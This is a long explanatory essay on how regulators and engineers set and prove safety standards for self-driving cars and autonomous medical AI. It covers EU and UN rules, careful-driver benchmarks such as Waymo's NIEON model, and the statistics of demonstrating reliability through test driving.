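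*Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (Myers and Saigol, 2020) turns such limits into tests. For each level of severity, a regulator would set the highest rate at which any one type of traffic situation may cause harm that severe. If the limit for deaths is one in 10 million hours, and cars meet a certain kind of risky merge once in 100 hours, a car may cause a death in at most one of 100,000 such merges. As in aviation, there is also an absolute rule: the car must never collide when everyone else behaves reasonably. The scheme also shares aviation's weakness, because a car could stay within the limit for each situation and still cause too much harm in total across hundreds of them.

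### Europe's one in 10 million

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) includes an optional safety criterion for driverless cars of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in 10 million hours. The figure appears in a footnote as an "indicative" criterion that "could be considered" when such vehicles enter the market. A manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services, so a car could be approved without anyone applying the figure.

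According to the JRC, the footnote's figure comes from aggregated data on current road accidents in the EU. So it reflects average driving, including by drunk or sleeping drivers. Under the regulation, manufacturers are also to consider, where data exist, how competent and careful drivers perform and what the latest technology can do. The JRC notes that the figure accounts for neither, and suggests that manufacturers tighten their criteria over time.

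The US death rate of 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles can be converted to deaths per hour by assuming an average speed. At 30 mph, 100 million miles take 3.3 million hours, so the rate is about 3.3 to 4.2 deaths per 10 million hours. The European figure is three to four times stricter. At 20 mph, the US rate falls to between 2.2 and 2.8, so part of the gap depends on the speed assumed.

Aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour applies to one failure condition, while Europe's figure for cars, 10⁻⁷ per hour, covers all deaths from the vehicle's operation, so aviation isn't necessarily 100 times stricter. A better comparison is with the British regulators' total for all of an airplane's systems, which was also 10⁻⁷ per hour, although a single airplane accident can kill hundreds of people.

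Besides this number, the regulation sets pass-or-fail tests. For example, at speeds up to 60 km/h, a car must avoid hitting a pedestrian who walks into its path in plain view. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the rules in March. It did not change the footnote, but it added an absolute requirement for cars that park themselves. At speeds up to 30 km/h, they must avoid every collision with people or obstacles in their path. This rule is realistic in a parking garage because a car there can nearly always stop in time.

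When the original regulation was in draft, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) objected that public authorities, rather than manufacturers, should set the acceptable level of safety. The objection has force, since a company that chooses its own criterion has an interest in choosing one it can meet. International rule-makers have nonetheless gone further in the direction ETSC opposed. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving in June 2026. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, explains that it relies on a safety case instead of a single clear-cut measure of performance. According to a meeting record on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, the drafts put more weight on company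 safety management and on monitoring after release than on strict pass-or-fail criteria.

### Why medicine accepted 87%

Medical regulators have approved autonomous AI with far lower scores. In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized IDx-DR, the first autonomous system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, eye damage that can lead to blindness. A nurse or assistant photographs the patient's eyes, and the software determines whether the patient should see a specialist, without a doctor reading the images.

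*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested an AI system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Thresholds fixed in advance required the system to detect more than 85% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly clear more than 82.5% of the rest. Among the 819 patients with complete results, it detected 173 of the 198 with more than mild disease and cleared 556 of the other 621. After adjustment for the extra high-risk patients in the trial, its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true sensitivity could have been somewhat below the 85% threshold.

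A system that misses one case in eight has less than one nine of sensitivity. The FDA could accept that because retinopathy usually develops over years and patients who test negative are told to return in 12 months, so there is often another chance to catch a missed case. The second test is not fully independent, since the software may misread the same eye again. A false alarm leads to an examination by a specialist. The alternative was also poor, since many people with diabetes skip their yearly eye examination, and earlier studies had found that ophthalmologists caught only between a third and three quarters of cases. The FDA also excluded patients with symptoms such as persistent vision loss, who need a specialist anyway.

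The low threshold was also easier to test. A few hundred patients were enough to measure an error rate of one in eight, but a trial of that size could not show whether an error rate was as low as one in a billion. Medicine, like aviation, sets stricter thresholds for errors that do more harm. An insulin pump that got one dose in eight badly wrong could kill its user within hours, and no regulator would approve it.

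US manufacturers of medical AI ordinarily need new FDA clearance for a software change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since 2022, federal law has let them seek approval for future changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Under FDA guidance finalized in December 2024, the plan describes the intended changes, the tests each must pass, the criteria for passing, and the risks involved. A manufacturer could, for instance, retrain an eye-screening system on images from a new camera and release the update without another application, but only if the update stayed within the plan and passed the agreed tests.

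## Should the standard be a human, and which human?

The FDA could accept an eye test that missed one case in eight partly because many patients would otherwise have had no examination. Many engineers and officials reason the same way about driving. If a machine doesn't drive a trip, a person usually will, so keeping the machine off the road until it meets an absolute standard may leave people with the more dangerous driver. On this view, the public should get the machine once it does less harm than the person it replaces.

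In 2017, an ethics commission set up by Germany's transport ministry made this a formal condition, under the name positive risk balance. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, trace the idea to the commission's second rule, which allows regulators to license automated systems only if they are expected to cause less harm than human driving. The third rule accepts unavoidable residual risk as long as the balance is positive. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, consider a positive risk balance necessary but not sufficient.

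To calculate the balance, engineers divide driving into types of situation, such as merging or passing a parked car. For each type, they multiply how often the car meets the situation by how likely it is to crash there and by how bad the crash would be. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) recommends adding up these products across the whole operating domain to estimate the car's total risk. Engineers then compare this total with the total for the human drivers they have chosen.

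### The average driver

The simplest standard is the average of all drivers, including those who are drunk, texting or half asleep. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, who run the Israeli self-driving company Mobileye, object in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (2024) that a computer can't get drunk, and that illegal and careless behavior heavily influences the statistics on human drivers.

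A small group of impaired drivers can noticeably raise the average crash rate, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose sober, rested drivers crash three times per million miles. Drunk or exhausted drivers cover 2% of all miles and crash 45 times per million. The average is then 3.84 crashes per million miles. A driverless car that crashes 3.5 times per million miles beats that average but crashes 17% more often than sober, rested drivers.

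Whether that car would reduce crashes depends on whose driving it replaced. If it replaced only sober drivers, crashes would rise. If drunk or exhausted people would have driven more than about 1.2% of the replaced miles, crashes would fall. The same robotaxi could therefore do a lot of good picking up passengers outside bars at night and slight harm on the morning commute. Some robotaxi passengers would otherwise have taken a bus or hired a professional driver. So the average driver can be the wrong standard even for someone who cares only about total crashes.

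Death rates also vary by road. Koopman and Widen cite Pennsylvania figures in which the death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest, the Pennsylvania Turnpike. Suppose the death rate for human drivers is 0.5 per 100 million miles on a turnpike and 1.5 across the whole state. A driverless car that used only the turnpike and had a rate of 0.75 would have half the statewide human rate, but its rate would be 50% higher than that of human drivers on the same road.

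The human standard also varies by country. Koopman and Widen put the death rate at one per 74 million miles in the United States and one per 192 million in the United Kingdom. A car twice as safe as average American driving would still be less safe than average British driving.

A fair comparison also requires the human to drive the same model of car, with the same safety features, on the same streets. American vehicles are 12 years old on average, and many lack automatic emergency braking. A new driverless car might be safer only because it has this feature. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy, because the safety gained from one feature hides the harm done by another. They cite Noah Goodall's analysis of early adopters of a driver-assistance feature, which estimated that their adjusted crash rate was 11% higher with the feature on than with it off. Those cars still crashed much less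 often than the national fleet.

### The careful and competent driver

Lawmakers have mostly preferred a stricter standard, a careful and competent driver. The global rules that the United Nations forum adopted on June 24, 2026 require, "as a general concept", safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver". *Automated vehicles* (2026), a British government consultation on Britain's own rules, quotes this requirement.

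A manufacturer must also show, mainly through its safety case, that the system poses no unreasonable risk, and must report safety problems to the authorities after release. According to Sidley, the draft sent for the vote set no quantitative performance requirement. Some of its language was absolute, including a rule that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". Read literally, that rule is far stricter than the human standard, since careful drivers sometimes cause collisions. The two are consistent only if the rule describes how the car should behave and the human standard describes how much residual risk is tolerable.

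Nobody has specified a crash rate for the "careful and competent" driver. The *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a proposal under discussion at the UN Economic Commission for Europe, would have each manufacturer explain how it determines and applies the concept. A manufacturer could compare its car with a reference driver, check it against a list of good driving behaviors, or do both, and the proposal doesn't favor either approach. Two manufacturers could therefore meet the same standard with quite different levels of safety.

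An older UN regulation, for cars that drive themselves while a person stays ready to take over, is more specific about which collisions are excused when the standard is a human driver. Nolte and colleagues note that it refers to collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. It also states that an automated system will be able to prevent only some of the collisions that a competent human could not.

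The new rules exist in two versions because the countries involved belong to two different treaties. Under the 1958 treaty, a car approved in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China voted for the version under a 1998 treaty, which has no such mutual recognition. A UN official estimated that the rules would take effect in January 2027, according to the Korea Herald. Under a United Nations treaty notice (2026), members of the 1958 treaty can object to the rules or decline to apply them. China told the forum that its national regulation would build on the draft but add more detailed provisions, according to UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Officials are still working on enforcement. In September, Britain pointed out that the regulation has no provision for assessing some of its requirements, according to a summary on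 GlobalAutoRegs.

### Britain's two aims

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 aims for authorized vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. It also aims for a positive risk balance, meaning that roads across Great Britain should be safer with the vehicles than without them. The Act requires ministers to publish a statement of safety principles and consider it when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally.

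Before the Act, the law commissions for England and Wales and for Scotland consulted on three possible standards: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer than the average driver. Everyone who responded wanted self-driving vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about the rest. The commissions' joint report also covers the view that all three standards were too low. The commissions left the choice to the government. When a previous government proposed the careful and competent driver as the standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it.

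The draft statement of June 2026 keeps that standard as a minimum and sets out ten principles. Most of them describe behavior, such as obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards, adapting to the weather and responding to emergency services. If a company uses human data for comparison, the data should represent unimpaired, undistracted, law-abiding British drivers in comparable places and circumstances. This is a harder standard to meet than the average driver, because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers.

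Ministers considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers or performance equal to the safest few percent of them, but decided against it for several reasons. British trials will be too small in the near future to show statistically whether a vehicle has met such a target. Crash rates vary by type of road, and local police data are sometimes unreliable. Collision counts also become available too late to inform a decision about release. Instead, the government will assess the whole self-driving fleet every year against the Act's two aims.

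The government expects that if a vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver in testing, the fleet will be as safe as such drivers and the roads will be safer overall. This part of its reasoning is weaker, because software may not generalize as people do. People who handle ordinary junctions well usually have the common sense to handle a strange one, so an examiner can infer a lot from a short drive with them. A car could drive perfectly in front of an examiner and still fail in a rare situation that any adult would understand.

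Defining the human more precisely would help. The Dutch vehicle authority, which is considering how to assess automated lane-keeping, defines the careful and competent driver as someone skilled enough to enter the training program for driving examiners. In British government workshops, one participant suggested the advanced driving test as the standard, and others liked the idea. Both standards are clearly above the average driver, and an assessor could find drivers who meet them and compare the car with those drivers.

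### The United States has no federal standard

The United States voted for the UN rules, but the vote did not change American law. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) explains in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) that countries in the 1998 treaty are expected to start a domestic process to adopt all or part of such a regulation. A country that finds it cannot do so gives written notice of the reason. Sidley's lawyers think the United States will almost certainly not adopt the UN text as its own regulation.

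Federal law requires vehicle safety standards to be specific and objective, which is one obstacle to using a human driver as the standard. A maximum stopping distance qualifies because any laboratory can repeat the test, but "as safe as a careful and competent driver" would first have to be converted into measurements.

American companies still choose which human drivers to compare their vehicles with, because as of March 2026 no federal regulation set a level of driving performance for automated vehicles. The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in Congress that February, would expand NHTSA's authority over these vehicles and aims to replace state rules with a federal framework. In July, NHTSA began updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases, work zones and the conditions for driverless deployment. The comment period runs until July 31, 2027.

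### Waymo's model driver

Waymo compares its self-driving system with a computer model called NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict"), which represents a driver who is sober and already looking at the danger when it appears. Few people manage that on every trip, so the model is a stricter standard than the average driver in an emergency.

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how Waymo uses the model. The tests cover only conflicts that another road user starts, for example by pulling out of a side street, and the Waymo car has to respond. Engineers first estimate when NIEON would react, using data from human drivers who had their eyes on the road. They fit a straight line that relates response time to "ramp-up time", roughly how long the danger takes to become obvious. If the line were 0.4 seconds plus 0.8 times the ramp-up time, the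 model would react after 0.8 seconds to a car that took half a second to become an obvious threat, and after two seconds to one that took two seconds.

The model then brakes or swerves. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a survey of such models, explains that NIEON's braking builds up at a constant rate until it reaches a maximum. The survey calls the model pioneering for including evasive steering as well as braking. Finally, engineers put Waymo's software through the same conflicts and count the collisions and, separately, the collisions that would injure someone. To meet the acceptance criterion, the software has to compare well enough with NIEON on these measures.

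Waymo can make the test harder by lowering the fixed part of the modeled driver's response time, which has much the same effect as choosing a faster percentile of human drivers. At 40 mph, a modeled driver who reacts 0.3 seconds sooner starts to brake about 18 feet earlier and avoids more collisions, so the software has to avoid more as well. Because Waymo chooses this setting, "as good as an attentive human" means little unless the company states what it chose.

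NIEON also represents only part of what a careful driver does. A careful driver slows down near a school before any child appears, which avoids many conflicts that a merely attentive driver would have to escape. These tests begin when somebody else creates a danger, so Waymo needs other tests to detect when a robotaxi creates one itself, for instance by turning across traffic or driving into a closed lane.

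Schumann, Engström and colleagues at Waymo and Delft University of Technology have since built a more general model, described in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (2025). They say earlier models usually covered one type of conflict or one aspect of the driver's response, such as its timing. Their model produces the timing, the choice of maneuver and its execution together.

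The simulated driver judges an approaching car by how fast its image grows, and cannot detect growth below a certain threshold. It considers several paths the other car might take, and at first gives more weight to those that obey the rules of the road. If the other car starts to break the rules, the simulated driver gives more weight to illegal paths. Its "surprise" builds up as events depart from its predictions and goals. Once the surprise reaches a threshold, the driver makes a new plan, weighing the danger of a collision against goals such as staying in its lane and avoiding harsh braking. The simulation also includes a 0.2-second delay for moving a foot between the pedals.

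In one simulation, the model was following another car at 34 mph with a 1.5-second gap when that car braked hard, and the model avoided a crash by braking alone. At 56 mph with a one-second gap, it braked and swerved. The researchers adjusted the model by hand to match how humans behave when a car ahead brakes and when an oncoming car crosses into their lane. They then tested it without further adjustment on a third conflict, in which a car turns into the driver's path at an intersection. The model closely reproduced detailed results from two driving-simulator studies, including one of the intersection conflict.

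That result matters for release because a benchmark needs to work in situations that weren't used to build it. NIEON needs a formula for response time, whereas in the newer model the response time follows from what the simulated driver sees and expects. The newer model is not fully general yet, because the researchers programmed the relevant traffic rules separately for each conflict and assumed that the other car would not react. A model that reproduces people faithfully will also reproduce their slow reactions, so a company using it as a benchmark would still have to decide how good the simulated driver should be.

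### What a good average can hide

A self-driving car that causes less total harm than even a careful human driver could still cause more harm to some groups. Koopman and Widen quote Goodall's example of a car that kills 1,000 fewer vehicle occupants but 100 more pedestrians. It saves 900 lives overall, but the new risk falls on people who may never have chosen to ride in one. In Koopman and Widen's own, deliberately extreme example, total deaths fall by half but every remaining victim is a child getting on or off a school bus.

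A 2020 European Commission ethics report recommended that no category of road user should face more harm than before, even if total harm falls. Britain's draft is slightly more permissive. Under its sixth principle, companies should avoid any "disproportionate" increase in risk to any group, although the consultation explains that overall improvement should not come at the expense of any group's safety. The European version is easier to enforce, since nobody has to decide what is proportionate. But taken literally, it could block a car that would save hundreds of lives if the car slightly raised the risk to one small group. A sensible compromise would be to treat any increase in risk to people outside the car as a defect that the company must fix, and to refuse or withdraw permission if the increase is large or the company can't fix it.

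A second objection concerns failures that no competent person would make. Koopman and Widen imagine a car that runs a red light and kills a pedestrian in a crosswalk while the licensed driver who switched on the automation is asleep. If a human had been driving, a court would probably find them negligent, whatever their record. They write that "someone who saves 1000 lives does not get a coupon for one free homicide". They want the law to hold the computer to the same standard as a human driver, and to make the manufacturer responsible when the computer doesn't meet it.

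Supporters of a net measure can reply that the pedestrian's death is no worse than the deaths the car prevented, and that more people would die if regulators banned the car. That is a sound argument for letting the car operate, but it doesn't justify excusing the manufacturer. A regulator can keep a car on the road because it saves lives overall, while a court orders the company to pay for a negligent crash. The case for withdrawing permission is much stronger if the same error keeps happening and the company could have fixed it at reasonable cost.

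Counting only at-fault crashes can also make a car look safer than it is. Suppose a robotaxi brakes so abruptly that other cars rear-end it twice as often as they rear-end human drivers. The law would normally blame the driver behind, so the robotaxi could have a perfect record on at-fault crashes while making the road more dangerous. Koopman and Widen therefore want a company's cars to beat human drivers on both at-fault crashes and all crashes regardless of fault. Counting all crashes also gives the car credit for defensive driving, such as waiting when a speeding car approaches instead of turning in front of it.

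Mobileye tries to combine these concerns in a two-part test. First, the average time between failures must be at least as long as human statistics imply, so that the cars do not add to the harm on the roads. Second, the system must eliminate unreasonable risk, and the company must disclose where it draws the line between reasonable and unreasonable. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua base the second part on the duty of care that people owe each other on the road. This part would rule out reckless maneuvers even in a car with an excellent average time between failures. The weakness is that the company draws the line itself, although publishing it at least allows regulators and courts to disagree.

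Waymo likewise holds that aggregate measures and judgments about single events should be used together. A system with a low crash rate can still have a few inexcusable crashes, which only a review of individual events will reveal. But that review might find a good excuse for each of ten crashes without revealing that human drivers would have had only five.

### How much safer do people want machines to be?

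Some people would avoid arguing over the exact comparison by demanding a large safety margin. *Ten Times Safer*, an essay in the transportation newsletter Changing Lanes, proposes that self-driving cars be ten times safer than human drivers overall and no worse in any single operating domain. The second condition stops a company from using a strong average to hide dangerous performance in one neighborhood. Koopman and Widen agree that a margin of ten or more would make small differences between roads, cars and drivers unimportant. But that margin is also more than a positive risk balance requires.

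The table applies several margins to the American death rate that they cite.

| Standard | Miles per death |
|---|---|
| Average US driving | 74 million |
| 10% fewer deaths | 82 million |
| Average UK driving | 192 million |
| Four to five times as safe as US average | about 300 to 370 million |
| Ten times as safe | 740 million |
| 100 times as safe | 7.4 billion |

The 10% figure comes from a 2017 RAND report, which popularized the idea that a modest improvement should be enough for release. Survey respondents tend to want much more. Liu, Yang and Xu asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk from self-driving or human-driven vehicles, then compared the levels at which the two were equally accepted. According to Koopman and Widen's summary, people might tolerate self-driving cars that were four to five times as safe as human drivers, but the risk would have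 to be about 100 times lower than with human drivers for people to broadly accept it.

*How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) reports three studies with 4,566 participants, which also found that people were reluctant to adopt self-driving cars without extremely high levels of safety. It offers two explanations. One is algorithm aversion, a tendency to distrust a machine's decisions even when it performs as well as a person or better. The other is the better-than-average effect. Most people believe that they drive better than most others, so a car that is merely safer than average seems less safe to them than driving themselves. Both biases proved hard to change.

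Bias is only part of the second explanation. Because a small number of very dangerous drivers raise the average crash rate, most people really are safer than average. In the earlier example, sober drivers covered 98% of the miles, and all of them had below-average crash rates. They would have been right to refuse a car that was only slightly safer than average. They might reasonably accept a car as safe as a careful, sober driver, which is a much lower standard than a hundredfold improvement.

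British evidence fits this reading. The government held six workshops on the careful and competent standard and found moderate support, which grew when participants understood that the standard was higher than that of the average driver. A separate study by DG Cities found that setting the bar above careful and competent drivers could significantly increase public support. Answers to such questions depend on wording, and few people intuitively grasp the difference between one death in 300 million miles and one in 7 billion.

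Survey figures are more useful for predicting who will buy a ride than for setting a legal minimum. Passengers who want a car 100 times safer than a human driver can wait for one, but pedestrians cannot choose which cars drive past them. Regulators therefore have more reason to strictly limit the risk to people outside the car.

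## Can very high reliability be shown before release?

Whichever human driver a company takes as its standard, it has to show that its car is at least as safe. The most direct method is to drive the car a long way and count its failures. This works well for common failures such as minor crashes, but deaths are so rare that the required distance is far longer than any test fleet can drive before release.

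### What a clean record proves

As with the chains of steps described earlier, a system that works with probability *R* on each use has probability *R*ⁿ of completing *n* independent uses without a failure. A system that is exactly 99.99% reliable therefore has a 5% chance of completing 30,000 uses without a failure, and a less reliable system has a smaller chance. If a system passes this test, engineers say the test has demonstrated 99.99% reliability with 95% confidence, because a system below that level would pass less than 5% of the time.

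To find the length of the test for any confidence level *C*, set *R*ⁿ equal to 1 − *C* and take logarithms:

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) ÷ ln(*R*)

Showing 99.99% reliability with 95% confidence requires 29,956 uses without a failure. When failures are rare, the number needed is about three divided by the failure rate, because ln(*R*) is almost exactly minus the failure rate and ln(0.05) is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend that surgeons use the same rule in reverse. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without a particular complication can say with 95% confidence only that its rate is below 3/300, or 1%.

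| Target | Failure-free use needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 99.99% reliability per use | 30,000 uses |
| US road death rate in 2013 (1.09 per 100 million miles) | 275 million miles |
| Aviation's limit for a catastrophic failure condition (10⁻⁹ per hour) | 3 billion hours |

A hundred cars driving nonstop at 25 mph could demonstrate 99.99% reliability per mile in 12 hours, but they would need 12.5 years to demonstrate a death rate no higher than that of human drivers. A thousand airplanes, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years to show that they meet aviation's target.

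A 95% confidence level doesn't mean that a system that passes has a 95% chance of being good enough. If a company tested 100 different cars that were all slightly too dangerous, about five would pass despite being too dangerous.

### When the test car fails

A system can still pass if it fails during the test, but the test must be longer. *MIL-STD-690D*, a US military standard for reliability testing, lists the hours needed to demonstrate a failure rate of one in 100,000 hours at 95% confidence. The test takes about 299,000 hours if no failures occur, 474,000 if the plan allows one, and 629,000 if it allows two. The three in the shortcut therefore becomes 4.7 with one failure and 6.3 with two. A test of 99.99% reliability grows from 30,000 uses to 47,000 and then 63,000, and a test of the road death rate grows from 275 million miles to 435 million and then 578 million.

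The company has to choose the number of permitted failures in advance. Suppose it plans a clean run of 275 million miles, has one death, and only then extends the test to 435 million. A car exactly at the limit then has two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to 7.6%. More extensions would raise it further.

Short tests also reject many good systems. *Reliability Test Planning for Mean Time Between Failures* (Kensler, 2014) considers a hypothetical drone that must average more than 100 hours between failures. A popular rule of thumb is to test for 300 hours and allow at most one failure, which gives 80% confidence that the drone meets the requirement. A drone that averages 200 hours would pass that test only 56% of the time. Allowing six failures in 908 hours gives the same confidence and raises its chance of passing to 83%.

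The problem is worse for a test that allows no failures. A car with half the human death rate would have a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. Even a car with a tenth of the human death rate would fail the test about a quarter of the time.

### RAND's "Driving to Safety"

The classic statement of the problem for cars is *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND study by Kalra and Paddock. They calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to support three kinds of claim. They used US accident rates from 2013 and assumed a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph.

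| Claim to support at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, after a test without failures | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| The estimated rate is within 20% of the true rate | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
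| The rate is lower than the human rate, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

The 8.8 billion miles follow from the random variation in counts of rare events. If a test produces *x* deaths, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √*x* deaths, or 1.96/√*x* as a share of the count. For a 20% margin, *x* must be (1.96 ÷ 0.2)², or about 96 deaths. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, 96 deaths take 8.8 billion miles. To measure its vehicles' death rate this precisely, a company would therefore have to run a test in which about 96 people died.

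For the third claim, Kalra and Paddock use the formula

*n* = λ × [(1.645 + 0.842) ÷ (*H* − λ)]²

where *H* is the human death rate and λ is the car's. The 1.645 sets the confidence at 95%, and the 0.842 gives a car that really is 20% safer an 80% chance of passing. If the company accepted a 50% chance, 5 billion miles would be enough. Because the formula squares the gap between the two rates, small improvements are very expensive to prove. A car that was only 5% safer would need 215 billion miles, which would take the fleet nearly 10,000 years.

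Even these figures are optimistic, because they depend on the human rate being fixed and exactly known. But that rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and many injuries and crashes go unreported. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone cannot show before release that a car is safe enough in terms of deaths and injuries. They recommend other testing methods, pilot studies, and regulations that change as evidence comes in.

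A looser claim takes fewer miles to demonstrate. A regulator could ask a company to show only that its car was no more than 10% worse than human drivers. If the car was really 20% better, the same formula gives about 5 billion miles instead of 11 billion, which is still far too many for a test fleet.

The size of the fleet is the easiest assumption to challenge. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 discussion on a system safety mailing list, Jones (2025) called the 400-year figure "just silly" because 100,000 cars, each driven for one hour a day on 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Lorenzo Strigini, who has studied software reliability since the 1990s, replied that RAND had asked whether to allow a vehicle's mass operation, which is a different question from how safe it is after it has operated on a large scale (quoted by Chambers, 2025, in the same discussion).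 Jones's arithmetic is right, but a fleet of 100,000 cars would expose the public to much of the risk that the test was supposed to assess beforehand. Waymo's 220 million autonomous miles by March 2026, which include years of public service, still fall short of the 275 million in the easiest test for deaths.

Crashes are common enough that driving can test how often a car causes them. In *Approach for a reliability proof of autonomous vehicles compared to human drivers*, Jäger, Krolo and Jäger (2025) start from the estimate that San Francisco ride-hail drivers crash once every 15,414 miles. They assume that each driver is mainly responsible for half of those crashes, or one every 30,800 miles or so. To show with 95% confidence that it matches these drivers, a driverless car would need to go 92,355 miles without causing a crash, or about 510,000 miles without causing one that carries a meaningful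 risk of injury. By February 2024, Waymo had driven 1.24 million miles in the city without a test driver. Jäger and colleagues attributed five crashes to its cars, up to two of them with such a risk, and concluded that the cars were at least as reliable as the human drivers. However, they had to judge fault themselves from brief crash reports, and the ride-hail estimate is disputed.

### Two results from 1993

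Computer scientists reached similar conclusions long before anyone tested robotaxis. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered aircraft software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a program would run for an average of 10 billion hours before failing, so testers who ran 10,000 copies nonstop would wait an average of 114 years to see one failure.

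The two NASA researchers also asked whether testers could save time by fixing each bug they found and extrapolating the improvement. In an earlier experiment, removing six bugs from a program had cut its failure rate from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1%. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. At ten inputs a second, finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years, because each remaining bug would cause a failure so rarely.

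*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) examines how well a period without failures predicts future reliability. If testers know nothing else about a program, and it has run for *t* hours without failing, it has about an even chance of running for another *t* hours without failing. After 1,000 hours, it therefore has about an even chance of lasting another 1,000, but only about one chance in 1,000 of lasting another million. Testers would need to observe a billion hours without failure to conclude that the program had an even chance of lasting another billion.

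A developer's record provides only limited evidence that its next system will be reliable. Littlewood and Strigini suppose that a development method has produced *n* successful systems in a row, and that nothing else is known about it. The chance that the next system succeeds is then (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, this is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance of failure. Mathematical proofs that the software is correct can help, but they apply to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may be wrong.

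Butler and Finelli saw only two options: lower the required reliability to a level that tests can measure, or stop relying on tests to measure it. Aviation mostly chose the second when it began to regulate how developers write and check software. The industrial standard IEC 61508 still highly recommends statistical testing for validating software at its strictest level. But according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard also recognizes that ultra-high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way.

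### What breaks the formula

The testing formula is valid only if the car and its surroundings stay the same, the test resembles normal use, and each mile is an independent trial. A test fleet does not fully meet any of these conditions.

Les Chambers, a systems engineer on the same mailing list, argued that changing a line of code or a parameter in a neural network invalidates any safety claim based on earlier operating hours. On that view, a fleet of 100 cars that received new software every month would drive only about 1.8 million miles with each version. A month without failures would then support a claim of no more than one failure in 600,000 miles, however many years the fleet had been driving. Chambers's rule is too strict for a change to the passenger's screen, but Littlewood and Strigini give a good reason to take it seriously for changes to the driving software. A bad fix can make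 a system worse by any amount, and testers can rule that out only by running the new version for a long time.

Conditions change too. A summer test may be a poor guide to performance in winter, and a new city brings new road layouts and driving habits. Test routes can also be unrepresentative from the start. Suppose a car fails only in heavy rain at night, which makes up 5% of customers' driving but 0.5% of the test. The test will show a tenth of the failure rate customers experience. Engineers can correct for this by weighting the results for each condition by its share of customers' driving, but they need enough test miles in heavy rain at night to estimate the failure rate there.

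Driving the same roads repeatedly may also add little new information. Suppose every car in a fleet always misreads a certain kind of junction. If the fleet drives through 3,000 randomly chosen junctions without a failure, the company can say with 95% confidence that fewer than one junction in 1,000 is of this kind. Driving through the same 3,000 junctions 100,000 more times would add 300 million trials without a failure but wouldn't improve that bound.

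Strigini accepts that these assumptions are usually wrong but still finds the formula useful. If a company's claim fails even when every test mile counts in full, its evidence is clearly inadequate.

### Counting what engineers already know

Developers know something about a car before it goes on the road. Bayesian methods use that knowledge to set a starting probability that the car is safe, then update it with the test results. NIST's *How can Bayesian methodology be used for reliability evaluation?* lists less testing as an advantage if the earlier evidence is encouraging. It lists as disadvantages that this evidence may be inaccurate and that customers may not accept it.

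A full Bayesian calculation needs a probability for every possible failure rate, and engineers rarely know enough to assign these probabilities, so they have to guess. When a test produces few failures or none, the conclusion depends heavily on those guesses. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) use conservative Bayesian inference instead. Engineers state only what they can defend, and the method uses the least favorable set of probabilities that fits those statements.

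In the paper's main example, the company aims for a car 100 times as safe as human drivers, or one death in about 9 billion miles. Before road testing, engineers are 90% confident that they have achieved this. They want to be 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as human drivers. In the least favorable case, a car that misses the goal is only just more dangerous than a human driver, so it is as hard as possible to detect.

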